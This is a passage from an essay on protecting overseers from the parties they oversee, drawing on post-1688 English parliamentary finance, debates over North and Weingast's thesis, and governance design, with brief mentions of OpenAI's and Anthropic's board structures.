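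Lenders also gained a stronger position. In 1694 the subscribers to a large government loan formed the Bank of England, which then handled the government's loan accounts. Lenders could now respond together, like Myerson's captains, so if the government stopped paying interest on past loans, it would have trouble drawing on new ones.

North and Weingast's figures show how much government borrowing changed:

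| Period | Government debt | Interest on selected loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1739–40 | £47.4 million | 3% |

The first long-term loans, in 1693 and early 1694, paid 14% interest. North and Weingast argue that lenders would not have supplied so much more money at falling rates unless they trusted the government more.

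### Did the new rules cause the change?

Later researchers have challenged almost every step of that argument. Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in *Constitutions and commitment*, found that British interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, reacted to political instability and moved with Dutch rates. This suggests that conditions outside England explain part of the later fall. Cox also reports Stephan Epstein's argument that England was belatedly copying financial methods already common on the continent. If property had become safer after 1688, we would expect returns on land and other assets held by charities to have dropped, but Gregory Clark found that they did not.

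Another objection, which Woodruff (2009) attributes to David Stasavage, is that a veto can stop a king from cancelling a debt without ensuring that anyone will raise the taxes to repay it. Cox agrees, and argues that Parliament's important new power was its veto over new borrowing.

Cox defends a narrower version of the original claim. Cox argues that lenders who distrust a king may refuse to lend instead of asking for more interest, so the amount of lending is a better measure than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693 but had £29.6 million by 1715. Cox also thinks kings were unlikely to rob charities, so the assets Clark studied were a poor test.

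War is another possible cause, since William needed very large loans to fight France. But in 1699–1700, after that war had ended, Parliament authorized new loans worth 46% of the Crown's yearly income, compared with about 5% before the Revolution. Parliament's control over money clearly grew, and this probably helped the government borrow. There is much weaker evidence that the new rules lowered interest rates or made ordinary property safer.

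Interest rates are only indirect evidence of whether the overseer was secure. More direct evidence is that Parliament has met every year since 1689, including under kings who disliked it. That fits the view that dismissing it had become too damaging for a king, though we can't tell from one country which of the many changes made the difference.

### Matching the protection to the failure

The English rules protected Parliament against several different dangers, and other overseers need different combinations of protections:

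| Feature | What it prevents | How the overseen party may get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | replacing most overseers at once | adding seats or waiting |
| Removal only by a third party | dismissal as direct retaliation | winning over the third party |
| An automatic successor | a period with no working check | influencing the choice of successor |
| Scheduled reviews | an overseer too afraid to start one | withholding staff or records |
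| Small, graduated sanctions | a sanction so heavy that the party attacks the overseer | treating the sanction as a fee |

If a board has nine seats and three come up each year, someone who controls appointments needs two rounds to replace a majority, which gives the current members at least a year to act. This protection disappears if the overseen party can dismiss members before their terms end, and it is weaker if that party can add seats, as happened to Russia's Constitutional Court.

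A third party helps only if it is independent. OpenAI's foundation can replace the company's directors, but most of the foundation's own directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, choose their own successors.

The party gains less from removing its overseer if a successor takes over automatically. If a rule had named the next Watergate prosecutor in advance, Nixon's dismissal of the first one might not have interrupted the investigation, provided Nixon had no say in the choice.

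Scheduled reviews help overseers because they don't have to decide when to start one. A chief executive may see an unscheduled inquiry as an attack, but has less reason to blame any one director for a review that takes place every March.

Graduated sanctions make each use of a check less threatening. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed them for business regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes a pyramid of responses. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves up through warnings and fines only if the firm keeps breaking the rules. At the top, it can take away the firm's licence.

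In the opening example, freedom is worth 90 to the party, and removing the overseer also lets it escape the current sanction. If the party expects to lose 100 by removing the overseer, it will accept a sanction of up to 10 but will attack the overseer to avoid one of 50. The overseer can therefore reuse the smaller sanction but not the larger one. A sanction of 10 is just enough to deter a violation worth 10 if the overseer detects every violation. If it detects only half, it needs a sanction of 20, which the party would resist unless it expected to lose at least 110 by removing the overseer. Small sanctions therefore work best when detection is good or the overseer has strong outside protection.

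Parliament developed a similar range of sanctions. Cox doubts that the threat to depose a king mattered much after 1688, because deposing one was so dangerous and costly. Cutting off money was milder but could lose a war if troops were already in the field. Parliament therefore came to hold ministers responsible for the king's acts and to force out those whose advice it rejected. The king lost a minister but kept his throne and his income, so he had less reason to fight back. Parliament could use this power repeatedly, partly because it could still withhold money if the king refused to dismiss a minister.

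### An overseer that nobody can remove

Protection from removal can also create an overseer that answers to nobody. The act of May 1641 set no date by which the Long Parliament had to face an election. In 1647 the Levellers, a radical movement with support in Parliament's army, called for Parliament to be dissolved because the same people had held power for too long. They wanted a new Parliament every two years.

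The army was also the outsider that had protected Parliament from the king. Parliament had made itself impossible to remove by legal means, so its opponents used force. In December 1648 soldiers kept out members who wanted a settlement with Charles. The remaining members had him tried and executed, then abolished the House of Lords. In 1653 Oliver Cromwell, the army's commander, used troops to expel these remaining members too.

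Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) describe a related dilemma in authoritarian regimes. Weak institutions make it hard for a ruler to commit credibly to sharing power. Power-sharing may still work if his challengers have force of their own, but then they can use that force for their own ends, as Cromwell did.

An overseen party may also find it cheaper to buy off the outside enforcer than to defy it. Suppose the enforcer would impose a penalty of 140 for removing the overseer, but would do nothing if paid 40. Removing the overseer then costs only 40, however large the official penalty. English kings tried something similar by giving members of Parliament paid posts. A law of 1701 would have barred holders of such posts from the Commons, but Parliament soon weakened it so that many could stay if their voters re-elected them.

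One way to limit both dangers is to make several bodies depend on one another. North and Weingast give this as part of the reason Parliament did not start behaving like the kings it had restrained. Parliament could not spend money alone, because the Crown had to propose the spending, the Commons to grant it and the Lords to agree. Neither house could remove a judge without the other, unless a court had convicted the judge of a crime. But North and Weingast concede that the designers worried more about restraining the Crown than about restraining Parliament, and that the limits on Parliament weakened later in the eighteenth century.

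Elections were another limit. The *Meeting of Parliament Act 1694*, whose preamble praised "frequent and new Parliaments", required the king to call a Parliament at least every three years and allowed none to last longer than three years. Unlike the act of 1641, it protected Parliament while still making sitting members face the voters.

Even this rule depended on the people it restrained. After 1714 the Whigs came to dominate the government and Parliament, and Cox notes that Parliament's audits of government spending fell sharply. In 1716 the sitting members extended the maximum length of a Parliament, including their own, from three years to seven.
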